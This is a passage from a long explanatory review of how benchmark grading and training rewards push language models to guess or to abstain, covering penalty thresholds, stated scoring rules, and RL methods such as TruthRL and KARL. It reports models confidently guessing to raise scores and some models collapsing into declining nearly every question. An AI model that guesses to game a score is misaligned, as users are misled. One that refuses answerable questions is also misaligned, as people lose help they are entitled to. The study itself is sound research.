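| MuSR | Open LLM | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Fixing software problems | The corrected program must pass tests |
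| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | Expert questions in many fields | Multiple choice, or comparison with the solution |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, whose grading model follows a written scale. The scale assigns 1 or 2 points to nonsense, 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" would therefore score higher than nonsense but might score lower than a helpful-looking answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the scale, and a grading model might apply it differently.

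IFEval is a slightly odd case because an abstention could pass one of its checks by accident. One task is to write a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and a script that checked each instruction separately would find no commas in "I don't know". Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), which describes the research centre's leaderboard, lists a script as the grader. So does the table in OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper, although the text of both versions says that several language models do the grading.

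The *Nature* version reviews the same ten benchmarks and reaches the same conclusion, with WildBench again the only exception.

Language-model graders can also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions, even in mathematics, so a confident wrong solution has some chance of earning a point. Faulty answer keys can have the same effect. According to a review that Ravikumar cites, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. When the key is wrong, a model that happens to choose the same wrong answer gets a point, while a model that declines to answer gets nothing.

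Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their influence, not at random. The sample leaves out leaderboards that rank models by people's votes, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know", including BBQ on its safety leaderboard. But the researchers set out to show only that the tests developers publicize mostly reward guessing, and the evidence for that is good. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on several of these benchmarks or closely related ones, and OpenAI has published similar results.

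### From a leaderboard to a model's behaviour

A benchmark can influence a model that was never trained on the benchmark's questions. Developers use benchmark scores to help choose between training datasets, model designs and training methods. If a version that guesses more scores a little higher, they may keep it and build the next version on it. Later versions would then tend to guess more, even if nobody wanted that. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize scores in this way throughout development.

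Their own experiment shows how this could block an improvement. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers were consistent. The model kept its first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of all questions, and right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject this method, as well as Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling of unfamiliar facts as "I don't know", which also lost some right answers.

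For the same reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much. In OpenAI's version of the paper, they compare guessing with the habit of starting responses with "Certainly". Developers can discourage that habit with one dedicated test, because dropping the word hardly affects a model's other scores. But a model that guesses less may do better on a hallucination test and lose points on almost every other test. The paper also quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction".

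Besides changing the grading, developers could penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told the publication IBM Think that this might have undesirable side effects. Researchers don't fully understand why ordinary next-word prediction works so well, so they can't be sure that a changed objective would produce equally capable models.

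Ravikumar says incentives act in three places. A training reward changes the model directly, a benchmark helps determine which models get released, and a company deploying a model in medicine or law decides how much a mistake matters there. He argues that changing how benchmarks are scored would mainly affect which models get released. It would affect training only where developers also use the benchmark as training data, as they often do with GSM8K.

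Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the math benchmark GSM8K made models more likely to invent the use of software tools they didn't have, even though the training included no tools. If the result is right, a habit of always producing an answer can spread well beyond mathematics. But a training reward caused the change, so the result doesn't show that a public ranking has the same effect.

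### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

The mathematics applies to a model or developer whose only goal is a higher score. It doesn't show how closely real developers fit that description, or what share of today's wrong answers is due to leaderboards. OpenAI writes on its website that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives, and that this is part of the reason hallucinations persist.

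People in the industry find the mechanism plausible. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said that external benchmarks push companies to maximize accuracy even if hallucinations increase. IBM develops language models, so its staff have some experience of this pressure. Hay's comment is a reason to look for the effect, but he gave no measurements of its size.

There are also rival explanations for guessing. Raters who prefer confident responses would encourage it even without leaderboards, and so would customers who switch to another chatbot when the first declines too often. A company might then train its models to answer nearly everything because that sells, and the high accuracy would be a by-product.

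Developers can also train for goals that benchmarks don't reward. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions and scored slightly lower than o4-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had abstained on about a third of the questions a year earlier. These models are evidence that leaderboards don't force developers to produce models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that many methods reduce hallucinations and that rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but they argue that each improvement has to overcome a loss of accuracy on the tests that attract the most attention. GPT-5 mini fits this account too, since OpenAI had to accept a lower headline score to get fewer errors. However, because the argument can fit both models that guess and models that don't, it is difficult to test by looking at released models.

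Ravikumar replies to the same objection with a more specific conjecture, that training for honesty works where a model can detect its own uncertainty but not where it is confident but wrong. He says he would stop calling benchmark reform a necessity if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of questions that nobody could answer in the circumstances, such as what time it is when the model has no clock.

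The conjecture is reasonable, but it gives limited support to Ravikumar's case for changing the grading. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer will usually give it whether or not wrong answers are penalized, because the expected score is high unless the penalty is severe. Penalties could still help in the longer run by giving developers a reason to correct the model's overconfidence. Ravikumar also acknowledges that his proposed test is only a substitute, because questions that nobody can answer differ from questions that a model answers wrongly with high confidence.

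Another objection is that accuracy is a good measure of what a model knows. A researcher comparing two models' knowledge of history may prefer that both attempt every question, because abstentions don't help with the comparison. Similarly, a benchmark of difficult mathematics doesn't have to measure honesty to be useful.

Kalai and colleagues largely agree, and don't propose abandoning accuracy. They want test writers to state in the question when wrong answers carry no penalty, so that a model can guess on a test without guessing everywhere else. The SimpleQA results support their view. When neither model was told how its answers would be scored, accuracy measured a mixture of knowledge and willingness to guess, and o4-mini ranked first. The ranking reversed when both were told to guess, and accuracy came closer to measuring knowledge alone.

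Better models and search tools would leave fewer questions on which the incentive to guess matters, because a model that knows the answer doesn't need to guess. OpenAI notes that some models already get nearly 100% on SimpleQA. But it argues that accuracy in real use will never reach 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on information that nobody can find. That seems right, so the problem probably won't disappear entirely.

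### What a causal test would look like

A direct experiment would start with many copies of one pretrained model. Separate teams or automated systems would each develop one copy, with the same computing budget and the same data and training methods to choose from. Half would choose between versions of their model by accuracy, and half by a score that deducts points for wrong answers. Both groups would have to use the same training rewards, or the experiment would measure the effect of reinforcement learning instead.

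The researchers would then ask the finished models new questions in ordinary wording and count the right answers, errors and abstentions. They would also need to make every model guess, to check that the two groups knew about the same amount. If the group selected by accuracy had a higher error rate, that would show that choosing models by accuracy can encourage guessing, and the difference in error rates would measure how much.

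Even this wouldn't show how strongly real companies respond to public rankings. To study that, researchers could wait for a major leaderboard to change its scoring, then compare later models from companies that compete on it with models from companies that don't. The two groups would differ in other ways, so the result would be less certain. Internal records of which model versions a company rejected, and why, would be more informative, but companies seldom publish them.

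Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Ravikumar reports a test of this kind, though a laboratory could have run one privately. The experiment with paired answers comes closest, but it shows only that a method that reduces errors would score worse on accuracy, not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Shi and colleagues provide better causal evidence, having increased abstention in reinforcement learning by changing the training problems and rewards. But the score in their work was the training signal itself, whereas a leaderboard can affect a model only through the decisions of the people who build it.

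## Penalties for wrong answers and scoring rules stated in the question

Under binary grading a wrong answer costs nothing, so an obvious remedy is to charge for it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays whenever this is above zero, which rearranges to

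*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. It is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3 points. The penalty for a chosen threshold is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an item instead of classifying it.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so answering beats abstaining when *p* > *t*. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this scheme into the penalty version. At a threshold of 75%, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Every model's total changes in the same way, so the ranking on a test stays the same.

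The table shows the scores of models A and B, the invented pair with the same knowledge, under four penalties. On 100 questions, model A got 50 right and 10 wrong and abstained on 40. Model B guessed on those 40 and finished with 55 right and 45 wrong overall.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Model A (abstains when unsure) | Model B (always guesses) | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
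| 0 | 0 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | −80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −40 | −350 | 0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint for 3, as Moon notes. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.

Model A overtakes model B once the penalty exceeds one-seventh of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%. Model B got the same share of its 40 extra guesses right (5 out of 40), so even a very small penalty makes those guesses lower its score. A model scores below zero exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is below the threshold *t*. At the highest penalty, the threshold is 90% and model A was right on 83% of the questions it attempted, so it does worse than a model that never answers.

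### Penalties in human exams

Students have faced such penalties for decades. Until 2016 the SAT, an American university admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That put the threshold at 20%, the same as the chance of a random guess being right. JEE Main, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, gives 4 marks for a right answer to a multiple-choice question and takes off 1 for a wrong one. The threshold is again 20%, but the questions have four options, so a random guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average. Both penalties are far milder than the ones in the table. They were meant to remove or limit the gain from blind guessing, and a student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

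Students with the same knowledge can respond differently to a penalty for wrong answers. Katherine Baldiga tested this with practice questions from the SAT history tests in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014). With no penalty, everybody answered every question. When she added a small penalty and presented the test as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores. Coffman and Klinowski's *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (2020) found that the gender gap in skipped questions on Chile's university entrance exam shrank by about 70% after the exam dropped its penalty.

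A penalty makes the score depend partly on how willing the test-taker is to take a risk, which is unfair if the exam is supposed to measure knowledge. The problem is less serious for language models, since users also want to know whether a model answers when it is unsure. But the exams suggest that announcing a penalty won't make every test-taker apply the threshold correctly.

### Why the rule should be in the question

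Models A and B each follow a fixed policy, and neither policy is best at every penalty. A model with the same knowledge could match the better of the two in each row by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when they do. At a penalty of 9, it could beat both by abstaining on a few more questions where it is unsure. It can adjust this way only if it is given the penalty, but graders have traditionally subtracted the points afterwards without including the rule in the prompt.

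Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an open rubric, a question that states how right answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. In their main version, they add a line after the question telling the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below, say, 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For a test of plain accuracy, they tell the model never to abstain. They chose to give credit for abstaining rather than penalize errors because they find credit simpler to understand, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

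They also state the rule because no single penalty suits every error. Making up an elevator weight limit that is too high does more harm than making up what an abbreviation stands for or making a small mistake while helping a student revise. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. If a benchmark applied an unstated penalty, developers could reasonably object that it was too high or too low, and a model tuned to a different penalty would lose points. Even an arbitrary threshold can be fair if the question states it, because every model is given the same rule.

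They also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. OpenAI argues that separate hallucination tests aren't enough. Adding the rule to a benchmark of short questions would be fairly easy. The questions and answer key could stay the same, and the test would need only an extra line in each prompt and a grader that recognises abstentions.

### The experiment with four frontier models

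Kalai and colleagues reused the paired-answer check to show how a stated rule changes incentives. In this check, a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without the check, presenting each question either alone or with the scoring rule. The table gives the average score per question, which equals accuracy when the penalty is zero.

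| Model | Consistency check | No rule, *L* = 0 | No rule, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
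| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the question stated no scoring rule, the check lowered accuracy by between 3 points (Claude) and 13 points (Grok). When the question stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every model's score, by 0.03 to 0.12.

A modified version of the check also raised accuracy by a point or two when the stated rule set no penalty for errors. The researchers asked the model to pick the better of its two answers in place of the consistency question, so it never abstained. The result shows that developers can adapt a method to a stated rule, but not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy, which no method allows.

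Stating the rule helped even without the check. Grok's score with a 1-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty, slightly more than it gained from the check alone. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude changed most when told to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, which narrowed its gap with GPT-5 from 12 percentage points to 4. Ordinary accuracy had understated how many questions Claude could answer, because Claude was the only one of the four models that often abstained when the prompt didn't mention scoring.

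With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. Each would have done better by declining all 4,326 questions. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may instead have estimated their chances reasonably but not applied the threshold to those estimates. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

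The experiment was meant as an illustration. The researchers used each service's default settings and did not equalise cost, so it is a poor basis for ranking the four models. It also covers only short factual questions, where two answers are easy to compare. Checking whether two long reports agree would be much harder.

### Announced payoffs and what models do with them

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already given models multiple-choice questions with the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal stated in the prompt. The prompt included an instruction to score as high as possible, and the model could choose an option from A to D or reply N to refuse. A control prompt contained the same question without the scoring.

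They used four main settings. The thresholds below follow from the scores, with a refusal earning nothing.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Answer if more than | Best policy for a model with no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% sure | Refuse |
| +1 | −4 | 80% sure | Refuse |
| +4 | −1 | 20% sure | Guess |
| +8 | −1 | 11% sure | Guess |

In the last two settings a model should never refuse, because a random pick from four options is right 25% of the time. The test can therefore detect models that refuse too often as well as those that refuse too rarely. Moon reports that frontier models refused more as the penalty grew but didn't make the choices that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the researchers gave them the decision by itself or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Models seem to have more trouble combining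 these steps than doing each one.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a longer prompt for the same purpose. They ask the model for a confidence score with each answer, state the scoring rules, and list five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 when *p* is above 70%.

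The table compares the researchers' prompt with a plain question and with a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The questions come from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, to count the correct answers it had withheld.

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong | Share of correct answers kept |
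|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain question | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 mini | Simple instruction | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain question | 99.9% | 44% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simple instruction | 70% | 33% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain question | 96% | 68% | 99.7% |
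| Llama 3 8B | Simple instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

The effects of the simple instruction varied widely between models. It worked well for Gemini, but it made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers and made Llama decline to answer almost every question. The longer prompt had more consistent effects and kept at least 80% of each model's correct answers.

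Each part of the prompt seems to contribute. When the researchers removed the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. When they removed the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25%. Apparently, having to state its confidence kept the model from declining questions indiscriminately.

Under the announced payoffs, though, all three models earned less than they would have by declining every question. Their answers were right 64%, 68% and 48% of the time, all below the 70% threshold. Declining would have earned 0.4 per question, while the published rates imply that GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21. Kalai and colleagues saw the same failure at their higher penalties.

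Another test makes it doubtful that GPT-5 mini was calculating with the payoffs at all. Under the ordinary payoffs, it withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. When a right answer earned 100 points instead of 1, it should have answered whenever it had at least a 2% chance of being right, yet it still withheld 40% of the wrong answers. When a wrong answer lost 100 points, it should have declined unless it was more than 99% sure, but it withheld only 47% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Only a larger reward for abstaining made much difference. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, GPT-5 mini withheld 78% of the wrong answers, but it still gave 68% of the right ones, giving up 39 points each time.

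Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a simpler method, which keeps only the answers for which the model states the highest confidence. When both methods answered the same number of questions, the prompt's selection was better by an average of 28.7% on their measure. Most of that average comes from Llama, whose result improved by 78%. For GPT-5 mini, the simpler method was slightly better, with 32% of its answers wrong compared with 36% for the prompt. If a developer can collect confidence scores and apply the cut-off in ordinary software, it isn't clear that letting the model decide whether to answer gains much.

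### A test of whether the threshold matters

A model can abstain more after reading a scoring rule without following the rule. Moon defines compliance as answering exactly when the model's own probability of being right exceeds the threshold *t*. Researchers can't observe that probability directly, but if it doesn't depend on *t*, they can check two consequences of compliance. As *t* rises, a compliant model never answers more questions, and it never answers a question at 90% that it declined at 50%.

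He tested the wording from Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on eight other models with up to 32 billion. The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 short factual questions. In the second row, the prompt also includes a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

| Models | Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
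|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 versions | Rule and reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | Rule only | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | Rule only | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Rule only | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | Rule only | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |

Including a rule affected how often the models abstained, but the threshold it set made little difference. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. With the reply line, the same change shifted abstention by less than 1 point. Average abstention was already 93% at that stage, which left little room for an increase, but it also changed little in some of the larger models that had plenty of room.

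Moon compared decisions on the same question across five thresholds. For an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% in the worst case, the decisions could not all have come from a compliant model with fixed beliefs. These figures might slightly overstate the failure, because reading a high threshold could make a model less sure of its answer, and some of the reversals could be noise.

The wording had larger effects than the threshold did. All of these versions concern the same 75% threshold, except the last, which has none:

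- With the rule stated as a 3-point penalty, the models abstained on 24% of questions.
- A fuller explanation, with the points for each outcome, raised this to 35%.
- A request to answer only if more than 75% sure, with no mention of points, lowered it to 10%.
- A sentence telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer produced 55%.

A benchmark that used only one of these sentences could easily mistake a model's reaction to the phrasing for a judgement about risk.

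The models may have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 50% and withholds it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. When the prompt posed the choice abstractly, without an actual question and answer, the average was 0.18. The test doesn't perfectly isolate the ability to compare the probability with the threshold, because some models gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to the stated probabilities, but this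 made little difference when they had to judge their own answers.

A developer can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead of leaving that to the model. Moon made each model answer every question, asked it whether each answer was true, converted its reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold himself. On average, this system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. It clearly beat the models' own decisions only at the lowest threshold. It also needed suitable calibration questions. When he calibrated it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and used it on PopQA, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining every time.

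These results are for small models, and Moon is a single independent researcher. The four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. But Moon cites other work in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence, so large models can also be more cautious than a stated threshold requires. The current evidence suggests that frontier models respond to stated rules, but imprecisely, and that many smaller models respond mainly to being given the option to abstain.

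Open rubrics can still be useful when models fail to follow them, because exposing this failure gives developers something to fix. But a benchmark should use several thresholds and report how abstention changes between them. A single threshold can't distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that has merely become more cautious.

### Choosing the penalty

Stating the scoring rule makes a test fair, but someone still has to choose the penalty. Anthropic has reported a net score for Claude Opus 4.6 that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than the usual threshold of zero but not right for every purpose. The choice of penalty can change which of two models scores higher, as it does for models A and B.

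Testing at several thresholds avoids the choice unless the scores have to be combined into a single figure for a leaderboard. Penalties and credit for abstaining are equivalent at any one threshold, but not when scores are averaged over several. Over the four thresholds in the first table, model B averages −91 points with penalties, far below the zero that a model scores by never answering. With credit for abstaining, model B scores 55 at every threshold, while the model that never answers scores 0, 50, 75 and 90, an average of 54, which puts model B slightly ahead. The penalty version gives by far the most weight to the strictest threshold, because the penalty is largest there. Publishing all the scores would be safer, although that is hard to do on a leaderboard that ranks models in a single list.

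### Questions that come without a rule

Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a scoring rule are closer to real use, because people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a train rarely say how sure it should be. A model could learn to behave well when it sees a scoring rule but keep guessing when it doesn't. With no rule, Moon's 12 versions abstained on 4% of questions, so any caution the rule produced was absent by default.

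Their defence is that people make this distinction all the time. Students guess in an exam because they know it is one, and don't guess in the same way when a friend asks them for directions. They argue that models are currently always in exam mode, and that a model that can recognise when guessing is welcome could be more careful elsewhere. This is plausible, but a stated rule gives a model no incentive to be careful when no rule is present. Developers would need tests with hidden penalties that suit the situation to create that incentive. Such tests would also show whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues mention this possibility, and add that assessing different harms is difficult.

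A company can also set the threshold itself. A firm that uses a model to answer legal questions could put a 90% threshold in its standing instructions, so its customers wouldn't have to mention one. How well this works depends on whether the model stays cautious when it gets other instructions. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples that showed it when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to the stated threshold, but the same instruction still made it lose its caution.

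### Users who want an answer

In a 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that people would quickly leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He also points out that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which is expensive for a free consumer service.

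The point about cost has some merit, because the paired-answer check needs two answers and a comparison for every question, while an ordinary chatbot produces one answer. The 30% figure is less convincing as a forecast. Models abstain at rates like that on benchmarks of difficult or obscure questions, and most of what people ask a chatbot is easier or isn't a factual question at all. The share of questions a model declines to answer would also depend on the confidence threshold, and a consumer service could choose a low one, such as 20%, which would still remove the wildest guesses.

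But Xing is probably right that a company loses customers more quickly through visible refusals than through errors that nobody notices. Changing a benchmark removes one reason to guess but leaves this commercial reason in place, so the reform seems more likely to succeed in fields such as law and medicine, where mistakes cost the buyer money.

### Answers that hedge

A careful person who is 60% sure often says so and gives the answer anyway. Scoring with three outcomes has no category for such hedged answers, so graders differ in how they classify them. Kalai and colleagues say they kept the three categories for simplicity and would like benchmarks to handle hedged answers.

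Hedging also makes abstention harder to measure. In Moon's tests with the rule alone, the grading model counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these didn't state the abstention in the first sentence. In three of the four model families, almost none stated it there. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" therefore found hardly any abstentions in those families. The program matched human labels less well than the grading model did, but the gap between their counts shows that a penalty score depends heavily on how the grader treats unclear replies.

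If the model attaches a number to its answer, the grader can score the hedge directly. Suppose a model says it is 80% sure. We can treat the answer as given at every threshold below 80% and withheld at every threshold above it, with credit *t* each time the answer is withheld. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 + *c* − (*q* − *c*)²)/2

where *q* is the stated probability and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets 0.98 if it is right and 0.18 if it is wrong. If it really is right 80% of the time, it averages 0.82. Claiming to be certain would earn it 0.80 on average, and claiming to have no confidence would earn 0.50, so it does best by being honest. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Moon notes that such rules are mixtures of the scores at single thresholds.

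Having the model attach a probability to each answer avoids having to choose one penalty, and it lets readers decide whether to rely on the answer. If the matter is serious, they can ignore an answer that is only 60% likely. The method works less well if the reader ignores the percentage, or if the model uses a word such as "probably", which has no agreed value. It also still rewards a right answer more than an admission of ignorance, as any sensible score has to, so a model gains by offering its best guess with a low number. If that guess is wrong and somebody passes it on without the number, it becomes a plausible error.

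## Training rewards that make abstention pay

A scoring rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the small models in Moon's tests mostly didn't. Developers can apply the same rule during reinforcement learning instead. The simplest version is a ternary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

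In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models this way, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took the training questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. They also trained versions with a binary reward, which gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. Each cell below shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over the four test sets and rounded.

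| Model | Documents | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Llama | No | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen | Yes | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Qwen | No | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

Models trained with the ternary reward gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than those trained with the binary reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. That is a good tradeoff for most uses. However, accuracy was higher than before training in only one of the four settings, Llama with documents, and Qwen without documents declined to answer more than two-thirds of the questions.

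Llama did at least tend to abstain on questions it was unlikely to get right. On a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. The version trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of the questions in that set incorrectly.

The researchers also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for an abstention and concluded that 0 was best. But they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a credit of 0 trains for. On CRAG with documents, a credit of 0 gave 56.6% right and 24.0% abstained, while a credit of +0.5 gave 50.5% and 33.7%. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2. Choosing a credit therefore requires a judgment about how much an abstention is worth, as choosing a penalty for benchmarks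 did.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

TruthRL and most of the methods that followed it use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the algorithm gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention. Under the ternary reward, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention is 0.875 above the mean, so its advantage is about +2.6. Each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4. Under the binary reward, all eight responses score −1, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

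As long as abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, the size of the difference has no effect in a group without right answers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it out. If abstaining earned −0.99 instead of 0, its advantage in this group would still be +2.6.

If one of the seven wrong answers had been right, the right answer would get +2.3, the abstention +0.9 and each wrong answer −0.5. Training would still favour abstaining, even though the model can sometimes answer the question. The ternary reward favours abstention in any group where wrong answers outnumber right ones.

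When all eight responses are abstentions, every reward is the same and every advantage is zero. If this happens on every question, the reward gives the model no further training signal and so can't push it to start answering again.

### Collapse into constant abstention

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw models approach this state when training the same versions of Llama and Qwen on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries to Google Search. Of the groups that could change how often the model abstained, those containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common early in training. Each of these groups pushed the model towards abstaining before it could get better at answering, which the researchers call the abstention trap. With the smallest batch size they tried, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With larger batches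 it avoided total collapse, but its accuracy still fell sharply at the start.

Group normalization isn't necessary for a collapse. Che and colleagues, who found that models stopped answering within ten steps, used an algorithm without it in their tests of whole models. Their explanation uses the probability *a* that the model answers. A small change in the model's tendency to answer changes *a* in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The factor multiplies the training signal from the reward, so the signal fades as the model stops answering.

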